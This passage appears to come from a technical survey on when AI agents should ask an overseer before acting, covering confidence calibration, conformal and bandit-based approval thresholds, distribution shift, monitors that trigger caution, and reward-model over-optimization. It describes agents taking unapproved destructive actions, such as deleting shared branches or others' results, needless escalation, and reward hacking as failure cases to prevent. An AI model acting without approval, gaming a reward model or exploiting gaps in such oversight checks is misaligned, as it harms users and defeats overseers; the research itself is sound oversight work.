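An agent at work rarely has either advantage. If it records a missing verdict as a loss of zero, each hidden mistake lowers *λ* and makes it more likely to act without asking, so it needs random audits. Late verdicts are less harmful. A delay of up to *D* decisions adds at most *D*/*T* to the bound, or five percentage points for a delay of 500 over 10,000 decisions. A judge who consistently understates losses can add the full size of that error to the bound, however long the agent runs. Asking can also fail as a safe baseline, for example when stopping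 to ask leaves a database half moved.

Overman and Bayati also say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions. The update reacts only after a loss, and the bound always allows at least one. Even with a target of 0.01% and a start at full caution, the bound permits 1.1 unapproved actions in the first 1,000 decisions, so an agent could delete a shared branch without approval and still be within the bound.

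## When the confidence score is miscalibrated

Most rules for when an agent should ask first are based on a confidence score, which can be wrong even when new actions closely resemble those in the calibration set. The score can be wrong in three ways, each with a different remedy.

A score can be *shifted*. Suppose every score is 0.10 too high, so the overseer approves 85% of actions scored 0.95 and 75% of those scored 0.85. The overseer is still more likely to approve an action with a higher score.

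A score can also rank badly. If the overseer approves 93% of all actions and the agent scores every one of them 0.93, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which actions to ask about. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the chance that a success gets a higher score than a failure (0.5 for a useless score). Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so scores with a good AUROC can still be much too high or too low.

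Finally, a score can be right on average but *wrong within groups*. Suppose nine-tenths of the actions with a score of 0.93 are deletions of local branches, which the overseer approves 99% of the time. The rest are deletions of shared branches, which the overseer approves 39% of the time. The average approval rate is 93%, which matches the score, so a check of all the cases together would show no error.

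### How a bias moves the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju showed that a constant bias *μ* in the agent's estimate moves its effective threshold from *τ* to *τ* − *μ*. Higher stakes make the agent more sensitive to bias. With *C* = 1,000*c*, a bias of only 0.01 lowers the threshold from 0.999 to 0.989, where the expected loss from acting is 11*c*. A negative bias raises the threshold, so the agent asks needlessly.

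They then tested eight language models from four families on cases from records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, Wikipedia comments and films, with a set of moral dilemmas as an extra check. Each model predicted what the person had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

To separate a model's caution from its self-confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first gave each model a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. A model's *implicit threshold* is the stated accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so by the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even when the hint was certain to be right. Under the cost rule, a threshold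 of 53% corresponds to treating an error as about as bad as two questions, and 91% to treating it as about as bad as 11, although the prompts gave no costs. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

Next they removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one set of loan cases to 27 points too high in one set of Wikipedia comments, so subtracting a constant from its scores can't correct both. The individual figures are rough because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

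The models made better decisions when the prompt stated the costs and they also had room to reason. For *C* = 4*c*, which puts the correct threshold at 75%, the share of decisions that followed the cost rule was:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

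Fine-tuning worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, however, it was right only about 84% of the time, and 48% to 68% of the time at *C* = 4*c*. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but the training had not taught it to estimate its own accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

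*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found that the problem lay in the estimates. Models decided fairly rationally whether to attempt a task given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too optimistic. Better estimates won't always be enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which withholds information that agents need, Claude detected its uncertainty but didn't act on it. By contrast, all seven models in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) sometimes asked for help when doing so was certain to lower their score.

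### Confidence in long tasks

Agents are often much more overconfident about long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished code was to be correct. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step of long web searches. The first three rows below come from the software tasks and the last two from the searches:

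| Model | When it gave its confidence | Average confidence | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | At the end | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | At the end | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At the end | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Five open-weight models | Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Five open-weight models | At the end | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |

On the software tasks, the confidence scores were far too high and nearly useless for ranking runs by likelihood of success. Doubts that arose during the work didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. In the searches, confidence was still too high at the end, but by then it was good for ranking runs. Li and colleagues attribute this late improvement to the agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes their earlier confidence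 irrelevant. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, the AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

Smaller models tend to be worse calibrated. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41.

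Newer models also differ widely in calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol was at least 90% confident in all 123 of its answers, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was that confident in 97 of its answers, and 95% of those were right. A 90% threshold would have caught none of GPT-5.6-sol's errors but most of Fable 5's. The test was small, and it probably overstates the overconfidence because its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

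All these studies measure whether the agent completed its task, not whether an overseer would have approved of its actions. An agent can correctly predict that a deletion will work but wrongly assume that the user wants it. The experiments on recorded human decisions come closer to measuring approval, though they involve single predictions.

### What each method does with a bad score

If the rule for when to ask treats the confidence score as a probability, all of the score's bias carries over to the decision. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a cutoff of 0.9 on an overconfident score kept 87% of the cases, but only 77.7% of the judgments in those cases were correct. Shaikh's handover rule has the same weakness, and its proven regret bound depends on calibration.

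Conservative bandits normally compute their bounds from the rewards they observe, without using the agent's confidence. Miscalibration becomes dangerous when verdicts are missing and a developer fills the gaps with the agent's own predictions. In the earlier example, with *μ*₀ = 0.8 and *α* = 0.1, the required total rises by 0.72 per decision. If the agent records 0.90 for each action but the overseer would approve only 60% of them, the recorded budget grows by 0.18 per action while the true budget shrinks by 0.12. After 100 actions, the record shows a surplus of 18, but the true budget has a deficit of 12.

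In safe reinforcement learning, a safety test on recorded tasks uses the overseer's verdicts and stays valid however overconfident the agent is. SafeOpt instead relies on its model's error bars. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* showed that error bars of a convenient fixed width often let SafeOpt break the safety limit, and Fiedler and colleagues report that a wrong bound on the function's norm also causes significant violations. Ensembles can fail similarly if their members share a bias. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success or failure before any work began. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A margin based on disagreement would probably have been small for many of the failures.

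Selective prediction and conformal methods avoid the problem because they use the score only to rank actions, and they set the threshold from verdicts. If every score is 0.10 too high, the calibration scores are too, so the threshold is also 0.10 higher and the agent acts in the same cases. This is why Jung and colleagues' cascade met its target when a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.9 usually missed it. The online version corrects for the shift only after the agent makes mistakes. If *λ* starts at the right level for a calibrated score and *η* = 0.02, raising it by 0.10 takes five more unapproved actions than the target rate allows.

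If the confidence score ranks actions poorly, these guarantees still hold, but the agent asks more often. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds for three small models on science questions to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. The average error rate was between 5% and 7% for all three, but Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions and Gemma-3-4B only 29%. Gemma spread its probability over several options even when its answer was right. It also made more mistakes before the thresholds were applied (22%, against 13% for Qwen), so the score explains only part of the difference.

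The error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of the runs, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5% of runs. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but the exact binomial bound is valid at any sample size. More likely, the limit was missed because the method tests 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. Fixed-sequence testing would remove this problem. Some runs may also have exceeded 10% only by chance, because each test set had just 586 questions.

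### Errors within groups

None of these methods limits errors within a particular group of actions unless someone calibrates for that group, because the overall error rate can be low even when the overseer nearly always refuses one rare kind of action.

One remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires the score to match frequencies within every listed group as well as overall. Another is to certify a separate threshold for each group. Either way, the developer needs far more verdicts. A 10% limit requires at least 29 approvals per group, so 50 kinds of action need at least 1,450 verdicts, or 3,300 if all 50 guarantees must hold together.

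Certifying each group separately also makes the agent act less often. When Salem and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard questions, no run of the two stronger models exceeded the error limit, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. They sorted the questions by the model's own confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a group where the score is miscalibrated, such as shared branches.

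A low error rate within a group can also mislead if the agent rarely acts on that group without asking. For this reason, *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports how much lower each model's coverage is in its worst-covered group than overall, and gives no error rate for groups with fewer than 25 answers. Similarly, if a coding agent asked first about all but three deletions on the shared server, the fact that the overseer would have rejected none of those three is weak evidence that its error rate there is low.

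### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration is enough when the score is shifted but still ranks cases well. The developer fits a curve that converts raw scores into observed approval rates, and the agent subtracts the margin for small samples and compares the result with 1 − *c*/*C*. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a curve based on a single feature reduced a small model's average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.032 without adding computation at run time. The confidence that Li and colleagues recorded at the end of each search would be a good candidate for recalibration because its AUROC was 0.85. A method that already sets its threshold from verdicts doesn't need this step.

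Recalibrating a score that separates successes from failures poorly makes it accurate on average but not useful. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a recalibration curve that reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Most of the corrected scores must then lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would ask nearly every time, as it should when it can barely tell its successes from its failures.

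A wider margin can hide the same problem. Suppose an agent with a score that doesn't predict approval faces 1,000 decisions, and the overseer would refuse 70 of the proposed actions. The developer widens the margin until the agent acts only 100 times. Unapproved actions fall from 70 to about seven, but only because the agent acts less often. The overseer would still refuse 7% of the actions taken, and choosing 900 actions at random to ask about would have worked as well. The developer can test the margin by checking whether selective risk falls as coverage falls. If selective risk stays flat, the agent needs a better score.

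Some changes to the prompt may improve the ranking. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, though neither gain was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered confidence about equally for good and bad code, which recalibration could also have done. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that giving coding agents more information about scientific tasks improved both their calibration and their results.

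Training can help more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence at each step that matched the final outcome of the task. On recorded runs of two kinds of text game and a simulated shopping site, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86, so part of the gain came from recognizing how far along a run was. With those two factors removed, the trained score still reached 0.63–0.81. In live runs, the trained model could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a score would be more useful for deciding which tasks to ask about before starting than for noticing that an attempt has gone wrong.

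## When conditions change

The overseer in the earlier example approves 99% of local branch deletions but only 39% of those on the shared server, and nine-tenths of past deletions were local. If the agent keeps one tally for both kinds, 9,300 approvals in 10,000 verdicts give a 95% lower bound of about 0.926. The agent then moves to a repository where half the old branches are shared, and the true approval rate falls to 0.69. The bound is close to the old approval rate but well above the new one, and ten times as many verdicts from the old repository would only raise it to 0.929.

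### Four kinds of change

In this example, the mix of cases changed, but the approval rate for each kind of deletion stayed the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, a change in which cases arrive but not in how likely any given case is to be acceptable.

The agent may also face a kind of action that is missing from its record. For example, after the agent has spent a year deleting branches, a user might ask it to change who can access the repository, and none of the 10,000 verdicts concerns access.

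The overseer's standards may also change. After an outage, a team lead might start refusing deletions that used to be routine. The proposals look the same, and only the verdicts differ. If the overseer had approved 9,900 of 10,000 local deletions, it would take about 380 refusals in a row to pull the lower bound below 0.95. But the agent has already stopped asking because the bound is so high, so it doesn't receive those refusals.

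Finally, the agent can cause the change itself. Suppose a repository has 90 old local branches and 10 shared ones, and the agent deletes 80 of the local ones. Half of the remaining branches are shared, although no user or overseer has done anything differently. An agent that searches for plans with high scores also shifts the mix of cases toward those where the approval model is wrong.

### How far coverage can fall

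*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that if the calibration cases all come from one distribution and the new case from another, the coverage of conformal prediction falls by at most the *total variation distance* between the two. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event. In the example, the share of shared branches rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4 and coverage could fall from 90% to 50%. That would happen if the prediction sets always contained the right option for local branches and never for shared ones. The same bound applies to conformal risk control, where a 5% limit on unapproved actions could become 45%.

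*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version for records in which every case may come from a different distribution. When the cases are independent, coverage falls by at most twice the average distance between the old distributions and the new one. The proof swaps the new case with each old case in turn and measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the whole sequence. If no swap changes it much, the new score is still about equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also sets out this argument.

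Under this result, coverage doesn't fall if a new repository differs only in ways that don't affect the scores, such as its file names. Any loss of coverage adds to the miss rate instead of multiplying it, so it matters most for strict targets. A distance of 0.02 makes little difference to a 10% target, but it could raise a miss rate from 0.1% to 2.1%.

A developer usually can't calculate the limit, because estimating the distance between the two distributions requires knowing both. The limit is therefore more useful for explaining why small changes do limited harm than for certifying an agent in a new setting.

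### How each method responds

| Change | Conservative bandits | Safe reinforcement learning | Fixed thresholds (selective and conformal) | Online controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of action | Its lower bound starts at zero, but a saved-up budget can still allow it | Methods that count visits give it the widest margin; a test of a whole policy doesn't cover it | The agent acts if the score is high | The agent acts if the score is high; the threshold rises after mistakes |
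| New mix of old kinds | Bounds on each action still hold | Estimates for each state still hold; a test of a whole policy doesn't | The certified average no longer applies | The threshold adjusts after mistakes |
| New standards | Old verdicts keep the bounds too high | Old verdicts keep the cost estimates too low | The error rate can rise without any sign | The threshold adjusts after mistakes |
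| Change caused by the agent | The basic methods ignore the effect of actions on later cases | The model includes effects within a task but not lasting ones | The cases drift away from the calibration set | The long-run limit still holds |

The bandit and reinforcement-learning bounds do best when only the mix of actions or states changes, because they track each one separately, which a fixed threshold does not. But these bounds assume that approval rates and transition probabilities stay fixed, so old verdicts count as much as new ones.

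An online controller can adapt to any of these changes, but only after the agent makes mistakes. With the step size of 0.02 from the earlier example, an agent with a threshold of 0.80 could take 11 actions in a row that the overseer would have refused before it started asking about every action.

### Thresholds tested under shift

In *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues compared several of these triggers using language models that choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. They set the thresholds on familiar tasks plus two datasets that stood in for unfamiliar ones, then tested them in ten new environments. Some environments had different subject matter or different proportions of correct answers. Others included requests that no listed option covered, or changed the list of options.

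In one environment, they removed the correct option, so every answer was wrong. The other nine, with three training runs each, gave 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions:

| Rule | Coverage, 0.6B model | Error rate | Tests above 10% | Coverage, 4B model | Error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
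| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal set with a single option | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

Both certified rules used fixed-sequence testing with a 10% chance of error, so about three misses in 27 would have been unsurprising even if nothing had changed. The learned score came fairly close to that number. It combined the highest probability with other signals, such as the lead over the runner-up and the number of options. Within each environment, it ranked errors barely better than the highest probability alone did. It probably did better overall because one threshold suited tasks with very different numbers of options. The conformal sets did worse partly because they don't limit the error rate among answers.

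The learned score isn't always the better choice. Without fine-tuning, a version of it with extra signals certified no threshold at this target on either Qwen3 model. With the highest probability as the score, one model still answered 24% of questions and missed the target in seven tests, while the other answered 53% and missed it in none. At a 5% target, several rules certified no threshold in most runs, so the models answered no questions in those runs and the lack of violations there is meaningless.

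Sometimes no threshold could have helped. Even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on financial news and on messages to a bank that had to be sorted into 77 categories. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found the same tendency in image classifiers. They applied growing distortions to a toy dataset and to photographs, and also tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital it hadn't trained on. As the shift grew, the accuracy of the answered cases fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. The classifiers made more errors and were, in Rabanser and Papernot's words, "over-confidently wrong," and abstaining became a less effective way to avoid those errors.

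### Reweighting old verdicts

If only the mix has changed, the old verdicts are still useful in different proportions. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced, multiplies the influence of each calibration case by

*w*(*x*) = how common such cases are now / how common they were before.

In the branch example, each shared deletion gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each local one gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The agent can estimate these weights without asking questions, because they depend only on what it proposes. A common way to do this is to train a classifier to tell old proposals from new ones.

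Weighting the old verdicts reduces the *effective sample size*, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Here 1,000 old verdicts have an effective sample size of 360. If only 1% of the old deletions had been shared, it would be about 40. The loss can be even larger for guarantees that have to hold for one particular calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group of cases becomes 21 times as common. Bounds that scale with this ratio are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

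Reweighting also works only if the old record contains every kind of case that now occurs and the overseer judges each case as before. It cannot estimate approval for a kind of case that has no past verdicts. If the overseer now refuses what they used to approve, the weights stay the same and the result is wrong.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested the method and 11 others on seven engineering datasets. Each method put an interval around its prediction, and the interval was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. In the hardest tests, the new cases lay outside the range of the training data, such as concrete older than any in the training set, or came from a new regime, such as an engine with an unfamiliar fault. Average coverage in these tests fell to between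 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

Weighted conformal prediction gave no usable interval for 85% of the hard cases. An agent using it would ask about nearly everything, which is reasonable when the record has little to do with the new cases. The intervals it did give were usually reliable, but on the concrete dataset it gave them for just 3% of cases, and only 67% of those contained the true value. Under milder shifts, it gave usable intervals for at least 99% of cases on the datasets with an effective sample size above 120, and for 24% on one with an effective sample size of seven. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones didn't produce usable intervals more often, so small samples were the main obstacle.

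When nobody knows what has changed, the developer can weight verdicts by age instead. Barber and colleagues give a verdict that is *k* decisions old a weight of *ρ*ᵏ, with *ρ* slightly below 1. If the distribution moves by at most *ε* per decision, coverage falls by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *ρ*). With *ε* = 0.0001 and *ρ* = 0.99, the loss is at most two percentage points. After a sudden change, the possible loss is *ρ*ᵏ after *k* new verdicts, so with the same *ρ* it falls below five points after about 300 verdicts.

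These weights don't weaken the guarantee if nothing has changed, and they help when the overseer's standards drift. In Barber and colleagues' test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it. But with *ρ* = 0.99, all the old verdicts together count only as much as about 99 new ones, so the agent can't certify a miss rate below 1% however long its record is.

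### Alarms and fresh verdicts

A monitor can track the agent's decisions and make it more cautious when something changes. Saeed and colleagues tried several monitors, including one that kept a running total of how far each new case lay from the familiar ones and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. It detected 97% to 98% of complete changes in subject matter or in the kinds of request, usually within about a dozen cases.

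But when the only change was how often each answer was the correct one, detectors that relied on confidence or distance caught at most 1% of the changes. Each case still looked familiar, and the model was as confident as before. A simpler test compared the model's last 50 answers with their usual proportions. It caught 95% and 99% of these changes after about 36 cases, with false-alarm rates of 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%. A coding agent could run the same check on the kinds of action it proposes. If shared branches usually account for five of every 50 deletions and now account for 25, the agent can detect the change without a verdict.

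After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues' system switched to the stricter of two thresholds it had already certified, so a false alarm could only lead to extra questions. They simulated streams of cases with a change partway through and measured the share of streams whose error rate exceeded 10% after the change. On a set of knowledge questions, this share fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

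The share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model on a set of user requests. The stricter threshold had cut coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer. Wrong answers still fell from about 1.0% to 0.4% of all cases. This kind of alarm therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but it can't guarantee a lower error rate among the actions the agent still takes.

Using distance to choose a threshold for each case changed very little. The system applied the stricter threshold to unfamiliar cases, but the two thresholds were often the same. Applying the stricter one to every case gave the fewest violations, three and two out of 27, but reduced the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this effect only when they analyzed the results afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

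Fresh verdicts are more informative than any of these signals, and they are the only way to find out that an overseer has changed their mind, so an agent has another reason to keep asking some questions at random.

A developer can then certify a new threshold, but results are uneven when the set of verdicts is small. Saeed and colleagues updated their models with data from the new environments and set new thresholds with 160 fresh labels each. The old thresholds had let the models answer none of the user requests. With the new ones, the smaller model answered 44.5% with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger one answered 67% with an error rate of 3.5%. On financial news, the models answered only about five and 22 questions, and got 40% and 27% of them wrong. The smaller model also exceeded the 10% limit on the original tasks.

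Coverage also depends on how a developer divides the data. Lawal and colleagues calibrated one method on readings from engines that the model had already trained on, and its coverage on new engines was 90%. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, coverage was 96%. To learn how an agent will behave in a new repository, a developer should likewise hold out whole repositories, since verdicts from a familiar one make the agent look more reliable than it will be elsewhere.

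### Unfamiliarity and low confidence

A model's confidence is low when it gives several answers substantial probability. A case is unfamiliar when it differs greatly from the cases in the model's record. Confidence can be high on an unfamiliar case and low on a kind that appears often in the record.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, showed that a model's confidence may react little to missing evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 questions about videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from six. Its median confidence was 0.9 both times. At the same confidence threshold, the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate among them stayed near 9%. The threshold still worked in that test, but an overseer watching the median confidence would not have noticed the loss of up to two-thirds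 of the frames.

In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, however, distance from familiar tasks on its own predicted errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and some knowledge questions resembled familiar ones but drew confident wrong answers. When they included distance in the learned score, violations across three target levels rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger. The score had been trained on two datasets where greater distance meant an answer was probably wrong, and this didn't hold elsewhere.

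Both signals failed when the correct option was removed. The text of each question stayed the same, so none of the cases counted as unfamiliar, and the full system still answered about 60% of them. A coding agent would face the same problem if a request was familiar but the overseer would refuse every plan on the agent's list.

This may also help explain why novelty detectors did better than confidence in the coin-collecting game but worse in many of the later tests with experts. Which signal works better depends on what changed. Letting either signal make the agent ask covers more situations but leads to more questions. Neither can detect a change in the overseer's standards, because familiar proposals still look familiar and the model's confidence in the old answer stays the same.

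### Abstaining under any shift in the cases

An agent has good reason to ask when the old verdicts support more than one answer to the new case. This is a better test than distance, which counts every difference, including harmless ones. Suppose the overseer approved deleting every merged branch in the old repository, and all of those branches were local. The rules "delete merged branches" and "delete local merged branches" fit those approvals equally well, but only the first lets the agent delete a merged branch on a shared server.

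*Beyond Perturbations* (2020) formalizes this as *PQ learning*. The learner receives labeled cases from the old distribution, *P*, and unlabeled cases from the new one, *Q*. It returns a predictor and a set of cases on which to use it, and abstains on the rest. With high probability, it must make few errors on *Q* and rarely abstain on *P*, whatever *Q* is. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, searches for rules that agree with the predictor on the old cases but disagree on the new ones, and abstains where they disagree. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same idea to detect harmful shifts between distributions.

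The guarantee doesn't limit how often the learner abstains on the new cases. It holds only if the true rule belongs to a known class and stays the same. If the overseer changes the rule, two candidate rules can agree and both be wrong.

An agent that can't study a batch of new cases in advance can't avoid asking some needless questions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, let an adversary insert any number of strange cases into an ordinary stream. The learner is penalized for abstaining on ordinary cases but not on strange ones. They proved that, even for some very simple classes of rules, a learner facing 10,000 decisions can't guarantee fewer than about three expected mistakes without risking at least 50 needless abstentions. To guarantee fewer than about 0.3, it has to risk at least 500. In their main setting, the learner sees every correct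 answer afterwards, but an agent usually doesn't.

In long tasks, the environment may also respond differently to the same actions. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that this makes ordinary guarantees for imitating an expert empty. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron to whole tasks. It starts with every policy that matches the expert's recorded actions and picks one to follow. It then selects a small group of the others as *validators*, and the agent stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The number of validators needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, which avoids the union bound over steps.

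The algorithm needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, but these don't have to include the expert's actions. Dashcam videos, for example, show where a driver went but not the steering commands. In the worst case, with 1,024 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the algorithm needs about 4.2 million recordings from each environment to keep both the rate of needless stops and the added cost (as a share of the highest possible cost) below 5%. Goel and colleagues also allow the expert to behave differently in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

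## When the approval model is wrong

Reweighting, alarms and abstention all rely on some feature that differs between the old cases and the new ones. If the approval model lacks that feature, it gives both kinds of case the same estimate and the same bound.

A lower confidence bound accounts for chance variation in a small sample, but not for errors in the model used to estimate approval. When that model is misspecified, no setting of its parameters matches the overseer's verdicts, and more data can't fix that.

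### One estimate for two kinds of action

Suppose a research group's agent deletes old folders to free disk space. Of the folders it has proposed to delete, 95% held temporary files, and the overseer approved 99% of those deletions. The other 5% held the only copy of someone's results, and the overseer approved 10% of those deletions. The approval model's only inputs are the command and the folder's age, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of folder.

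After 10,000 verdicts, about 9,455 of them approvals, the 95% lower bound on approval is 0.94. If a deletion the overseer would not approve is ten times as bad as asking a question, the agent acts without asking whenever the bound is above 0.90, so it deletes both kinds of folder. For a results folder, deleting without asking is, in expectation, nine times as bad as asking.

The agent's task then makes things worse. Results folders tend to be larger, so deleting one frees more space. Suppose the agent drafts several plans for each task, each with a 5% chance of targeting a results folder, and picks such a plan whenever there is one:

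| Plans drafted per task | Deletions that hit a results folder | True approval rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.17 | 0.94 |

When the two kinds of folder are evenly mixed, the true approval rate is about 0.55, far below the bound of 0.942. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain the gap, because the agent chooses by disk space and every plan has the same approval score. Correcting for 50 candidates with a union bound lowers the bound only to 0.938. More verdicts from the old mix raise the bound to 0.944 after 100,000 and 0.945 after a million, so the agent becomes more confident in a figure that describes neither kind of folder. An alarm that counts proposals by kind doesn't go off either, because the records show only deletions of old folders.

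Bayesian updating doesn't correct the error either. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when no model in a class is true, the posterior generally concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the example, the closest single rate is 0.9455. With a uniform prior, 95% of the posterior lies between about 0.941 and 0.950, which excludes both 0.99 and 0.10.

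The agent has enough verdicts to tell the two kinds of files apart. Suppose that among the first 100, 94 of the 95 verdicts on temporary files were approvals and none of the five on results were. With uniform priors, this record is about two million times as probable under a model with a separate approval rate for each kind as under a model with one rate. But the agent can compare the models only if someone recorded which folders held results.

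### Over-optimized reward models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they select or train responses to score highly on a reward model. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call *over-optimization* or *reward hacking*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a stand-in for human judges. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. Gao and colleagues then used a small model to pick the best of *n* responses and checked the large model's score for each pick. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the picked responses and ordinary ones, the gain in true score followed

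*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the small model and its data. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back at zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence for the best of *n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If the true score peaked at 20 candidates, it would therefore be back where it started at just under 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. More training data reduced the problem.

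One remedy is to use an ensemble of approval models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate over-optimization, based on experiments with synthetic labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found a more limited benefit. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models pretrained with different seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they usually picked different ones.

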